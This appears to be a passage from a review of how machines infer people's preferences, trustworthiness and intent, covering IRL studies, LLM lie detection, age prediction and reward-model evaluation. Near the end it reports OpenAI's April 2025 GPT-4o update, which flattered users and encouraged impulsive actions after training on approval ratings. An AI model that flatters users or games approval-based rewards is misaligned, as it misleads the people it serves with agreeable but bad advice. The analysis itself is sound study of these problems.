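The correlation of 0.5 is less encouraging than it looks, because the share of X's requests completed is a strange measure of trustworthiness. Helping Z counted as turning X down, so someone who alternated fairly between the agents could complete only about half of X's requests, while someone who always favoured X could complete them all. The measure correlated at 0.8 with favouritism towards X. The self-rating also included questions about X in particular, so the correlation of 0.5 may have arisen partly because people who favoured X knew they did.

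The correlation of 0.1 for honesty is hard to interpret for a different reason. Very few people lied or gave up, even in the group meant to be tempted. Some may have behaved well because an experimenter was on a call with them while they played. Almost everyone therefore had a perfect honesty score, and a score that hardly varies can't correlate strongly with anything. The true correlation could plausibly be anywhere between −0.2 and 0.4.

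The story about friendship seems to have affected what people said more than what they did. On a seven-point scale, the group that imagined X as a friend rated their benevolence towards X at 4.6 on average, compared with 3.6 in the basic group. But in both groups about 60 per cent of deliveries went to X.

### Strategy and ground truth

Centeio Jorge and colleagues conclude that people's playing strategy and their view of what was worth the effort mattered most. Their evidence is mainly people's answers to a question about their goals. They added the question after a pilot with four people, so 50 answered it, and each could choose several goals. Thirty-nine wanted to collect as many products as possible and 34 to be as fast as possible. About half chose products that looked easy to recognise, and a similar number chose ones that were close. Only two set out to help X in particular. Some participants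 said they didn't see the agents as teammates.

A person could therefore turn down X because the milk was closer than the bread, and the agent would record this as a lack of goodwill. IRL has the same problem when a person's options and their downsides are unknown. The navigation app would make a similar mistake if it rated the woman as less trustworthy for ignoring a request that would have taken her ten minutes out of her way.

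The study can't show whether the weak correlations are due to poor cues or poor self-knowledge. To find out, the researchers would need the correct values for each person's ability, benevolence and integrity, which they say are not available. People find it hard to rate their own ability without knowing how others did, and someone who lies in the game may also lie in the questionnaire.

The problem is less serious for ability than for the other two traits, because a machine can check whether someone completes the next task. The game could also detect lies with certainty, because the location of every product was recorded in it. But even a complete record of someone's lies in a ten-minute game with imaginary customers would be weak evidence of whether they would lie about a locked gate.

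### Telling people how far the machine trusts them

If a machine acts on its estimate of a person, the person may want to know what the estimate is. Centeio Jorge, Dumitrescu and colleagues (2025), in *How Should Your Artificial Teammate Tell You How Much It Trusts You?*, tested several ways of telling them. In their experiment, 120 people, mostly students, worked with a simulated robot to find and rescue victims of a disaster. The robot kept separate scores for searching, clearing obstacles and rescuing:

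artificial trust = belief that the person can + belief that they will

Both beliefs started at 0, and the person's actions raised or lowered them by 0.1, 0.2 or 0.4, depending on the task's importance. Sending the robot to a badly injured victim who wasn't there lowered both by 0.4. The robot also adjusted its belief that the person would do a task, on the assumption that people prefer easy tasks. It acted on its trust only after it had seen enough consistent behaviour to be confident.

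One group received no information about the robot's trust. A second saw it in a bar chart, and four others received explanations as text or with charts, either immediately or in occasional summaries. All four explanations increased people's trust in the robot and their satisfaction compared with the first group. On a five-point scale, average trust was 3.66 without information and between 4.09 and 4.24 with explanations. The bar chart alone made no significant difference to trust or satisfaction, but it wasn't significantly worse than the explanations. Different students had built the different versions, so the study can't show which format works best.

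The robot also rated people as more competent in three of the five groups that received information, including the one that saw only the bar chart. Average ratings in those three groups were 0.80 to 0.82, compared with 0.66 for people who received no information. People in these groups may have become better teammates, but the messages also showed them how to raise their ratings. For example, the robot's trust rose when someone announced that they were about to search an area, and fell when someone reported a victim without first announcing the search. A person who understood this could raise their rating by announcing more, without searching any better.

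Some of the explanations also went beyond the evidence. If a person reported a badly injured victim who wasn't there, the robot told them they had lied, although they could have been mistaken.

Most participants earned high scores, so the experiment provides little evidence about how people react when a robot says it distrusts them. Centeio Jorge and colleagues think such messages could damage the collaboration, but consider it ethically problematic to hide the robot's distrust or deceive people about it.

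### Separating kindness from taste

The supermarket study measured goodwill by whom people helped. IRL can look for it in the reward function instead. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, assume that what a person maximises in a group is

own reward + λ × average reward of the others,

where λ is the person's altruism. At λ = 0 they ignore other people, at λ = 1 they care about the others' average as much as their own reward, and a negative λ means that they want the others to do badly.

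Kindness and taste can produce the same behaviour. Suppose the woman walks to the station with Ben, for whom the quiet street is 4 minutes better than the noisy one, even after allowing for the detour. She chooses the route and takes the quiet street 73 per cent of the time. With β = 0.5, this means that the quiet street is 2 minutes better for her once her concern for Ben is included. She may like quiet herself, or she may be doing Ben a favour. We could find out by watching her walk with Cem, for whom the quiet street is 2 minutes worse:

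| Value of the quiet street to her alone | λ | Takes it with Ben | Takes it with Cem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes better | 0 | 73% | 73% |
| The same as the noisy street | 0.5 | 73% | 38% |
| 4 minutes better | −0.5 | 73% | 92% |

In practice the observer doesn't know what Ben and Cem want either, so it has to infer everyone's tastes and altruism together. Villin and Dimitrakakis prove that, with unlimited data, the observer can recover every λ exactly and each person's own rewards up to a constant if each person appears in two groups whose other members behave differently enough. A new companion works like a second environment in ordinary IRL, because the consequences of a person's actions depend partly on what the companion does. With only one group, the usual ambiguity from potential shaping remains even if the observer already knows every λ.

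The proof assumes that everyone knows what the others want and chooses by the softmax rule, given how the others behave. It also assumes that each person cares equally about everybody. In the supermarket study, benevolence meant goodwill towards a particular partner, so a woman who liked Ben and disliked Cem would violate this assumption.

For real records, which are limited and noisy, they use a Bayesian method that estimates everyone's policies first. It then looks for tastes and altruism levels under which each policy is close to a softmax response to the others. One test simulated a kitchen with three chefs, two of whom worked each shift. One liked delivering meals, one liked cooking them and one liked both, and all were indifferent or slightly hostile to each other. The method received 1,000 recordings, either all from one pair or divided among the three possible pairs. An AI then replaced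 one chef and tried to show various levels of altruism towards the other. Zero is a perfect score, and for the first two rows 1 is what random guessing would achieve:

| Error in | One pair observed | All three pairs observed |
|---|---|---|
| Altruism | 0.076 | 0.008 |
| Chefs' own rewards | 0.225 | 0.016 |
| How well the remaining chef did with the AI | 0.330 | 0.025 |

The last row shows why the separation matters. If the estimate of what a chef wants still contains some of the chef's hostility to a colleague, an AI trying to help may pursue the wrong things. With an earlier method, making the AI more altruistic didn't help the chef and sometimes made things worse.

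Observing one group is sometimes enough. In randomly generated three-player games, a second Bayesian method had an altruism error of 0.059 with one group, compared with 0.040 with several. But with four players, one group was usually not enough. All the players in these tests were simulated and followed the assumed form of altruism, so the results don't show whether a single number can describe how real people care about each other.

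### Cooperation that comes and goes

Economists have recorded how people cooperate in public goods games. Each player receives some money every round and decides how much to put into a shared fund. The organisers multiply each contribution and divide the result equally among the players. Each dollar a player contributes might return 40 cents to each of four players. The group gains 60 cents, but the contributor loses 60 cents, so a selfish player who thought only about the current round would contribute nothing.

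People usually contribute a good deal at first and less over time. Contributions reflect more than goodwill, since some people may misunderstand the rules, while others contribute early to keep the group cooperating and stop near the end to exploit it.

Hausladen, Engel and Schubert (2026), in *Identifying Latent Intentions via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, analysed 50,390 decisions by 2,938 people. They first used dynamic time warping to cluster players whose contributions followed a similar pattern over time. This technique can match two people who both suddenly stopped contributing, even if one stopped in round 3 and the other in round 7. The clustering also took into account what the other members of each player's group contributed.

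They then used a form of IRL in which each player has two possible reward functions, one cooperative and one selfish, and can switch between them from round to round. The program estimates the probability that each reward function was active in each round. Allowing two of these "intentions" instead of one gave the largest improvement in predicting decisions the program had not seen.

The researchers found six groups of players in ten-round games. One group contributed almost nothing throughout, while two kept contributing, one of them even when others did not. A fourth cooperated until some point and then stopped abruptly, and a fifth reduced its contributions more gradually. The researchers call the sixth group "Switchers" because its members had about an even chance of changing intention each round. Across all game lengths, Switchers made up 21.4 per cent of players. Earlier classifications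 had left between 18.5 and 32 per cent of people in categories such as "confused" or "other".

Hausladen and colleagues argue that other players should be patient with Switchers, because a selfish round is often followed by a cooperative one. They analysed existing games and didn't test this advice. Switchers responded only weakly to what others did, so patience might help more by keeping the other players cooperating than by changing how Switchers behave.

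It is also unclear whether Switchers' intentions change at all. Someone who chose between high and low contributions by tossing a coin would also change about half the time and ignore the other players. The proportion of Switchers fell from 41 per cent in seven-round games to 34 per cent in ten-round games and 10 per cent in twenty-round games, and no group in the thirty-round games met the definition. The researchers suggest that people explore at first and settle on a strategy as they gain experience, but the decline would also fit players who begin without understanding the game.

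Repeating the analysis on random samples of the players produced nearly the same groups. But 27 per cent of players in the ten-round games resembled another group more closely than their own. If a machine used these groups to decide whether to rely on a particular person, the person's classification would often be doubtful.

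## How language models judge people's trustworthiness and intent

In the previous section, the app used a formula to judge the woman's trustworthiness. If it wrongly rated her report of a locked gate as unreliable, a programmer could trace the mistake to a particular number, such as an assumed error rate of 30 per cent for people who report from memory. Instead of using a formula, a developer could now give a language model her report and account history and ask whether to believe her.

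A language model will judge a person's trustworthiness or intent when asked, but it has no explicit model of human behaviour that a programmer can read or correct. Any assumptions it makes about honest and dishonest people are spread across billions of parameters learned from text. It can explain its judgement, but the explanation may have little to do with how it reached that judgement. Researchers therefore often study these judgements much as psychologists study people's, by changing one detail of a description and checking whether the judgement changes.

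### Lending money to a stranger

*A closer look at how large language models 'trust' humans*, by Valeria Lerman and Yaniv Dover (*Proceedings of the Royal Society A*, April 2026), examines how language models judge people's trustworthiness. Lerman and Dover ran 43,200 simulated experiments with five models in five scenarios. The models' decisions included how much to lend a small-business owner, how much to donate to the founder of a nonprofit, whether to trust a babysitter and how to rate a boss. About a thousand people took part for comparison.

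Both the people and the models favoured those who seemed competent, honest and well-intentioned, qualities that roughly match the ability, integrity and benevolence in the supermarket study. According to Hebrew University's *The Hidden Logic Behind AI’s Judgments of People* (2026), people combined these qualities into one overall impression, while the models scored each more or less separately and applied the scores more rigidly. In some cases, though, a person's trustworthiness barely predicted the model's decision.

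Age, religion and gender also affected the results when every other detail was identical. Older people often got better outcomes, though sometimes worse ones. Religion had the largest effect in scenarios involving money, and gender mattered for certain models in certain scenarios. The same trait could improve outcomes with one model and worsen them with another, so whether an applicant got a loan could depend on which model the bank used.

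Dover was surprised that the models' biases could be more systematic than people's, and sometimes stronger. A prejudiced model affects applicants at every bank that uses it, not just those a single loan officer sees. Hebrew University adds that such biases may be harder to detect, but that seems doubtful for a bank that looks for them. The bank can give the model the same application twice, changing only the age, which is hard to do with a loan officer.

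The applicants were invented, so the models didn't have to infer anyone's honesty from a record of real conduct. No applicant ever repaid or defaulted either, so no decision could turn out to be right or wrong. The experiments show how a model weighs honesty once it has reason to think someone is honest. They don't test the harder problem a bank faces, which is finding out whether an applicant is honest.

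The form of the evidence can reverse a model's judgement. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026) compares two ways of measuring whether models trust human experts more than algorithms. Most models gave the human experts higher ratings when asked directly, but most chose the algorithm when they had to pick between a human and an algorithm after seeing both track records. Only two models favoured the same side in both tests: Llama 3.1 8B favoured the human and Claude 3 Sonnet the algorithm. If models are equally inconsistent about individual people, a developer can't find out how a model will treat applicants by asking how much it trusts them.

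### Trust signals inside three models

Researchers can also examine the internal computations of open models. In *Do You Trust Me?*, Yeo, Churina and Jaidka (2026) studied versions of Llama, Qwen and Mistral with seven or eight billion parameters. They used 1,400 personal accounts of purchases, which readers had rated for trustworthiness on a five-point scale.

A language model processes text in layers, each with several dozen components called attention heads that combine information from different words. The researchers recorded the output of every head at the end of each account. For each head, they then trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict from that head's output alone whether readers had given the account a high or low rating. They trained the probes on 80 per cent of the accounts and tested them on the rest.

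The best probe was right 66.9 per cent of the time for Mistral, 66.5 per cent for Llama and 61.8 per cent for Qwen. Training the models on the ratings made the signal clearer but left it in the same places, so the models had apparently already learned it from ordinary text. Probes also worked well for how fair the writers had found the experience, how certain they had felt and how responsible they had held themselves.

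These peak figures are probably too high, because Yeo and colleagues mention no separate data for choosing the best head. Llama has 1,024 attention heads, and the test set contained about 280 accounts. If half the accounts had high ratings, 1,024 probes that guessed at random would average 50 per cent, but the best would typically score about 60. The signal is probably real, though, because probes of each layer's combined output did at least as well, and there are far fewer of those to choose from.

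The signal reflects how trustworthy the writer seemed to readers, so a fluent liar would count as trustworthy, and an honest customer who wrote a muddled review might not. A probe also shows only that the information is present in the model, not that the model uses it when deciding whom to believe. Testing that would require altering the signal and checking whether the model's decisions change, which the researchers did not do.

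### Spotting lies

Lie detection is a stricter test, because in at least some studies the researchers know which statements are false. People do badly at it. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) summarises decades of research in which people tended to believe what they heard and recognised truths better than lies. They can reach about 70 per cent accuracy with structured methods, such as scoring a transcript for particular kinds of detail.

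Loconte, Festor and colleagues (2026), in *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection*, combined 25 years of research on programs that classify written or transcribed statements as truthful or deceptive. The table compares their main result with results from earlier reviews. Guessing would score 50 per cent:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Programs that count single verbal cues | 55% |
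| Standard interviews | 56% |
| Looking only for details that someone could check | 60% |
| Scoring the content of statements by hand | 70% |
| Interviews that make lying mentally harder | 71% |
| All automated methods in the new analysis | 74% |

Large language models did not raise the figure. Researchers mostly prompted them without training them for the task, and the models did 1.2 percentage points worse than simple statistical methods. Smaller language models trained for the task did 3.5 points better than the statistical methods. The literature search ended in March 2025, so the analysis includes no models released since.

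Even 74 per cent may be an overestimate. Only one report in eight used statements whose truth the researchers could fully verify. More often, researchers told some participants to lie and trusted them to do so, although people often build lies out of true experiences. The most widely reused dataset took its genuine hotel reviews from TripAdvisor and paid online workers to write the fake ones, so a program could score well by recognising where a review came from. Accuracy fell by almost 5 points when researchers tested programs on a different dataset, and in some studies it fell to chance when the subject changed, for example from false opinions to false statements about what someone intends to do.

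*Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (2026), a more recent test, found language models little better than guessing at detecting lies. They were right 54.6 per cent of the time, about the same as unaided people. They answered "true" 58.3 per cent of the time overall, but this rate depended heavily on which psychological theory of lying they were given. It was 88 per cent with truth-default theory, which holds that people normally assume others are honest, and 32 per cent with the verifiability approach, which looks for checkable details. Accuracy varied much less across the theories, from 51 to 59 per cent.

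Two detectors with the same accuracy can therefore treat people very differently. Suppose half the statements are lies and both detectors are right 55 per cent of the time:

| Share of "true" answers | Honest statements believed | Lies caught |
|---|---|---|
| 88% | 93% | 17% |
| 32% | 37% | 73% |

The first detector misses most lies, and the second accuses most honest people.

The wording of the prompt matters too. *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (2025) reports that models leaned towards "true" when given a simple prompt. Smaller models called more statements deceptive when asked to reason step by step. Larger models, GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, leaned towards "true" whatever the prompt, and were not notably more accurate. The paper suggests that the models judge whether a statement is plausible instead of whether its author is sincere. Judging plausibility would be little help to the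 navigation app, since a locked park gate is plausible whether or not the report is sincere.

### How many honest people get flagged

Most people who report a locked gate are telling the truth, which makes even a fairly good detector hard to use. Suppose the app receives 1,000 reports and 50 of them are lies. A detector that is right 74 per cent of the time about both lies and honest reports will flag

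- 0.74 × 50 = 37 of the lies, and
- 0.26 × 950 = 247 of the honest reports.

Only 37 of the 284 flagged reports, or 13 per cent, are lies. A flag is still evidence, since it raises the probability of a lie from 5 to 13 per cent, but an app that banned everyone it flagged would ban nearly seven honest people for each liar and miss 13 liars. An app that believed everyone would be right 95 per cent of the time, compared with 74 per cent for the detector.

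The detector could improve by taking into account how rare lies are and flagging only the most suspicious reports. The programs that Loconte and colleagues analysed made too little use of such information. They averaged 83.6 per cent accuracy when 90 per cent of the statements were of one kind, so they would have done better by always choosing that kind.

Asking a person to review the flagged reports may not help much. Loconte and colleagues cite experiments in which human involvement made an accurate detector worse, and others in which people relied too heavily on the program's advice. If a report says a gate is locked, the app would do better to ask the next person who walks past it, which would settle the question without judging anyone's character.

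### The same words from people with opposite aims

A question can't be true or false, so a language model has even less evidence about why someone is asking it. Suppose a user asks the app which streets near the station are empty after ten at night. A woman walking home may want to avoid them, while a mugger may want to wait there. If both would use the same words, the wording provides no evidence about which of them is asking. A better algorithm wouldn't change this, just as it couldn't identify the right reward function among several that fit the same behaviour.

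The fact that someone asks at all can still be evidence. Suppose one user in 10,000 is a mugger, and muggers are 20 times as likely as other people to ask this question. Then about one in 500 of those who ask is a mugger:

20 / (20 + 9,999) = 0.2 per cent.

If the app refused to answer, it would turn away about 499 people with harmless reasons along with each mugger. It could ask why the person wants to know, but it would have to detect lies to rely on the answer.

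The app therefore has to choose a response without knowing the user's aim. Here it can suggest the busiest route home, which helps the woman and is of little use to a mugger. Sometimes no answer helps well-meaning users without also helping malicious ones. The decision then depends on how much the information would help the well-meaning majority and how much harm the few others could do with it. A one-in-500 chance that a user means harm may be acceptable if the worst likely result is a stolen phone, but not if it is hundreds of deaths.

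### Age prediction in ChatGPT

A company that stores a user's history has more evidence about that user than a single request provides. OpenAI uses such evidence to estimate whether a ChatGPT account belongs to someone under 18. *Our approach to age prediction*, which OpenAI published in January 2026 while introducing the system, lists how long the account has existed, the times of day when the user is active, patterns of use over time and the user's stated age. *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, an OpenAI help page updated in late November 2026, adds the general topics the user talks about. The prediction can override the date of birth a user entered, and it may change as the user keeps chatting.

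If the system predicts that a user may be under 18, the account stays active but moves to ChatGPT for Teens. This version may show less of some content, such as graphic violence, dangerous viral challenges, and sexual or violent roleplay. Android Authority reports that the system treats users as under 18 when it can't tell their age. This default protects more teenagers but misclassifies more adults. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes complaints from adults placed in teen mode, some of whom saw proving their age as an invasion of privacy.

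An adult moved into the teen version by an updated prediction can appeal at any time through Persona, an outside company, with a live selfie or a government ID. In Italy, Persona may ask for both. It deletes the images within seven days, and OpenAI receives only a date of birth or an estimated age. OpenAI stops predicting a user's age once they have verified it. For other users, the availability of verification varies by account, and in late November a fault in the mobile apps was showing the option to people who couldn't use it.

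OpenAI acknowledges on its help page that the prediction "is not perfect" but gives no error rate. Even a good system could put many adults in teen mode. If one account in ten belonged to a teenager and the system classified 90 per cent of each group correctly, half the accounts in teen mode would belong to adults. The number of successful appeals wouldn't give the error rate, because some adults won't appeal and teenagers whom the system classifies as adults have little reason to complain.

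YouTube has a similar system, and Biometric Update's *For ChatGPT, OpenAI rolls out age inference system similar to YouTube’s* names Roblox, Substack and Reddit among the other companies that use Persona's checks. All of them can correct a wrong guess because age is on record. An adult whom ChatGPT mistakes for a teenager, for example, can show a passport. A company that used the same kinds of signals to predict misuse couldn't correct its mistakes this way, because no document could prove that the woman who asked about empty streets was only trying to get home.

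## Testing whether inferred preferences hold up

No record exists of what a person really wants, so researchers have to test inferred preferences indirectly. Some tests are much harder to pass than others:

- **Prediction:** Does the estimate predict choices the program has not seen?
- **New environments:** Does a machine that acts on the estimate still do well when circumstances change?
- **Endorsement:** Would the person agree, on reflection, that this is what they want?
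- **Use:** Does the estimate stay right once a system acts on it?

Suppose the walker stops at a bakery on most evenings. An app that has only counted her stops can predict next month's, but one that has inferred she likes cake can also find her another bakery if this one closes. She may be trying to give up sugar, though, and wish the app would keep her away from both. Even if she is happy to eat cake, she may tire of it if the app leads her past a bakery every evening, and its estimate of her preferences will then be out of date.

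Prediction is the easiest to test because the records already exist. The Google Maps researchers, for example, counted how often their program's best route matched the one the driver took.

### Good predictions and bad training

A reward model can predict people's choices well and still be a bad guide for training a language model. Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, meaning how often it scores the better answer higher. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) made this test harder, mostly by requiring the model to score the one correct answer above three incorrect ones, and then checked how well the results predicted practical usefulness.

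Researchers had each of 113 reward models pick the best of 16 answers from the same language model. Reward models with higher benchmark scores picked better answers, with a correlation of 0.87. But when the researchers used 17 reward models to train a language model with PPO, the benchmark scores were mainly useful for identifying the weakest reward models. Those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good results. High-scoring reward models often didn't help if they were built from a different base model than the language model being trained.

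*R-Align* (2026) describes training the same small language model separately with two reward models that had similar benchmark scores. Rewards rose steadily in both runs, but the language model's performance on independent tests kept improving in one and collapsed in the other.

Training a language model against a reward model changes the answers that the reward model has to judge. If the reward model overrates some unusual kind of answer, this will barely lower its score on a benchmark with few such answers, but training will produce more and more of them. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) therefore recommends measuring accuracy on the prompts used in training, since accuracy on a standard benchmark may be misleading.

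### Changing the environment

A machine can also behave well in one environment despite having inferred the wrong preferences. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which a person prefers A to B and B to C, but the machine infers that she prefers A to C and C to B. The machine still goes to A, as she would want. If A becomes unreachable, it goes to C, her least preferred option, instead of B.

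No algorithm can guarantee that inferred rewards will transfer when the transition probabilities change. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that the same is true when the discount factor changes, for any model of choice that potential shaping leaves unchanged.

To learn a reward that is more likely to transfer, the algorithm in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* first uses demonstrations from the expert in each available environment to get a rough estimate. It then repeatedly picks the environment where another demonstration would add the most information. In experiments, it needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than other methods to learn an equally transferable reward. Its theoretical guarantee assumes the observer knows the relevant features and how noisily the expert chooses.

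### Measuring the distance between reward functions

Since nobody can test a machine in every possible environment, Gleave and colleagues proposed comparing the inferred reward function with the true one directly. Subtracting one from the other doesn't work, because potential shaping and changes of scale alter the numbers without altering the best policy. Their measure, EPIC (equivalent-policy invariant comparison), first converts each reward function to a standard form:

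C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)],

where A is a random action and S and S′ are random states. Any potential cancels out. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two standard forms over a chosen mix of transitions, called the coverage distribution:

distance = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

The distance between two reward functions is 0 if they are equivalent, 0.71 if they are uncorrelated and 1 if they are opposites. Calculating it exactly requires the reward for every possible transition. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) points out that this is feasible only in small environments. In larger ones, researchers estimate the distance from a sample of transitions.

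Gleave and colleagues proved a limit on how much a person can lose if a machine follows the best policy for the inferred rewards instead of the true ones:

loss ≤ 16K × ‖R‖ × distance / (1 − γ)

‖R‖ is the overall size of the true rewards. K is large if some transition is much more common under either policy than in the coverage distribution. The limit applies even in untested environments, as long as the coverage distribution includes the transitions that matter there. But it can be very loose. In a neighbourhood of 100 corners with three turns at each, K could be as high as 30,000. With γ = 0.9, the limit would then exceed the walker's largest possible loss unless the distance was below about 0.001.

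In practice, the distance was more informative than this suggests. Gleave and colleagues tested learned rewards in a maze where a simulated object has to get round a wall. They trained new policies on each reward function, first in the original maze and then with the wall moved. Scores closer to zero are better:

| Reward function | Distance (random movement) | Distance (random and expert movement) | Original maze | Wall moved |
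|---|---|---|---|---|
| True rewards | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Learned from reward labels | 0.036 | 0.026 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.069 | 0.057 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| AIRL, states only | 0.572 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, states and actions | 0.776 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| "Mirage" | 0.017 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

The policies that AIRL trained alongside its rewards scored −5.4 and −5.1 in the original maze, about as well as a policy trained on the true rewards. But the rewards worked only for the movements those policies already made, so a new policy trained from scratch failed in the same maze.

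The researchers designed the "Mirage" reward function to make the measure give a misleading result. It matches the true rewards everywhere except near one spot behind the wall, where the reward is larger than at the goal. Random movement rarely reaches that spot, so the first distance is tiny. The problem shows up only with a broader coverage distribution.

### A distance for a particular environment

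Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, criticise EPIC because its limit depends on the size of the rewards instead of on how much is at stake, meaning the difference between the best and worst policies. Their own family of measures, called STARC (standardised reward comparison), uses the transition probabilities of a particular environment. One version replaces each reward with

c(R)(s, a, s′) = E[R(s, a, S′) + γV(S′)] − V(s),

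where V is the value of each state under a fixed reference policy, such as choosing at random. The result is how much better an action is than the reference policy's average. The measure then scales both reward functions to the same size and takes the distance between them. Skalse and Abate, who used a distance of this kind to study misspecification, note that almost all pairs of reward functions are about 0.5 apart, so a score of 0.5 is no better than picking one at random.

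The distance depends on the environment, as the park gate example shows. Suppose the walker can choose only at the office. The park is then worth 8.645 and the road 8.1, both under her true rewards and under the altered ones that penalise turning towards the gate. In both cases the park is 0.27 better than the average of the two, so the distance is 0. Once the second gate opens, the park is 0.475 better than average under the true rewards and 0.425 worse under the altered ones, and the distance rises to 1. A developer should therefore calculate the distance for the environment where the machine will be used. EPIC would have given a distance above 0 from the start, because it also compares rewards for moves that are not yet possible.

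Skalse and colleagues prove that the worst-case loss in the chosen environment, as a share of what is at stake, lies between two constant multiples of the STARC distance, so the loss is small if and only if the distance is small. EPIC gives no lower bound on the loss. Gleave and colleagues explain that no measure could give one for all environments, because if every action led to a random place, even a completely wrong reward function would do no harm.

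Across 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments, the correlation with actual losses was 0.86 for STARC and 0.78 for EPIC. STARC was less accurate in a continuous simulation of a robot arm, where the researchers had to estimate it from samples. It gave a distance of 0.90 between two equivalent reward functions, which should have been 0, but it still ranked the alternatives correctly.

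Both measures require the true reward function, which nobody has for a real person. Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing the results of different learning methods, since a result that several methods produce is more likely to be right. But methods that share a mistaken assumption about people could all produce the same wrong result.

### Language models with a known objective

Language models trained on a known reward function offer a rare chance to check the results of IRL. In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) trained two small models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to produce less toxic text, then tried to recover the reward function from the models' behaviour. They used a maximum-margin algorithm to search for a reward function that scored the trained model's non-toxic text above toxic text from before the training.

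The researchers report an accuracy of up to 85 per cent, but their detailed results give 84 per cent for the smaller model and 89 per cent for the larger one. These figures measure how often the inferred rewards correctly separated toxic from non-toxic sentences, not how closely they matched the original reward function. Both slightly outperformed the original at this task, so neither was an exact copy of it. The researchers had also supplied examples of toxic and non-toxic text, so the program didn't have to discover that the training was about toxicity. Someone auditing a model with an unknown objective would not have that help.

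As a further test, the researchers trained new models on the inferred rewards. For the smaller model, the probability of toxic output was 12.4 per cent before training on either set of rewards, 6.7 per cent with the original rewards and 6.2 per cent with the inferred ones. For the larger model, the figures were 23.7, 22.2 and 22.3 per cent, so even the original rewards made little difference.

When the original training had gone badly, the accuracy of the inferred rewards fell to about 50 per cent for the smaller model, no better than chance. Successful runs produced several reward functions that classified sentences about equally well but gave them very different scores. Some mainly penalised toxic text, while others mainly rewarded harmless text. Joselowitz and colleagues see this variety as useful to a developer who wants to choose among them, but it also means an auditor can't tell from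 good accuracy which objective the developer used.

Most studies of language models' values have no known correct values to check their results against. In *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) inferred how much weight models give to being informative and being kind from what the models would say about, for example, a friend's bad cake. The inferred weights predicted unseen answers with half the error of randomly chosen weights. They also shifted as expected when the researchers told the models to put one goal first. This is good evidence that the weights describe the models' behaviour, although it doesn't show that the models have separate internal goals.

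### Clicks and stated preferences

Social media companies infer preferences on a very large scale. Their ranking algorithms predict which posts someone will like, share, reply to or linger over, and the companies treat this engagement as a sign that the person wants to see those posts.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, asked 806 Twitter users whether they wanted to see more tweets like the ones in their feeds. The researchers compared the first ten tweets chosen by Twitter's algorithm with the ten most recent from accounts each user followed. Users rated the algorithm's tweets only 0.06 standard deviations higher than the recent ones, and they rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm,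 so engagement was a misleading measure of what users said they wanted.

The algorithm also showed more angry tweets and more tweets hostile to political opponents. Milli and colleagues simulated an alternative that ranked the same tweets by people's answers. This reduced both, but largely by removing tweets from the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. The simulation had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, half of them selected for engagement, so a larger pool might give a better result. People also gave quick answers about each tweet rather than considered judgements about what to read.

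Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, compared what 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) said they valued, such as tradition or caring for others, with the values that posts expressed. Posts from accounts they followed matched their values fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.30. The posts the algorithm promoted did not:

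| Match with the person's own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Posts the algorithm promotes | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Posts the person likes | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts the person reposts | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts the person replies to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

Replies may explain part of the mismatch. X has given a predicted reply up to 27 times as much weight as a predicted like, but people often reply to posts they object to. An algorithm that counts an angry reply as approval has the wrong model of human behaviour and will show people more posts that anger them. Epstein and colleagues have not yet tested this explanation experimentally, and the engagement figures come from only 149 people. In a second study, the match was slightly positive for Republicans but again negative for Democrats.

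### The sycophantic ChatGPT update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. According to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the training had included a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI thinks the combined changes in the update weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The update also changed other things, including how the model used memory, so we can't tell how much of the problem came from the ratings.

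The new model did well in most of OpenAI's tests before release. The small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, but the company measured this with ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, which rely on users' approval and so can't reveal when that approval is misleading. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. It later called this "the wrong call" and promised to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the metrics look good.

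In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That would help if people come to regret having been flattered, but not if they stay happy with bad advice because they never find out it was bad.

### People who know that a system is learning

People may also change their behaviour because they know a system is learning from it. Suppose a woman would get 1 unit of enjoyment from a cat video, but expects that if she watches it, the system will show her ten more, each in place of something she would enjoy 0.3 units more. She would lose 3 units later by watching, so she skips it. A program that assumes she thinks only about the current video will conclude that she doesn't like cat videos.

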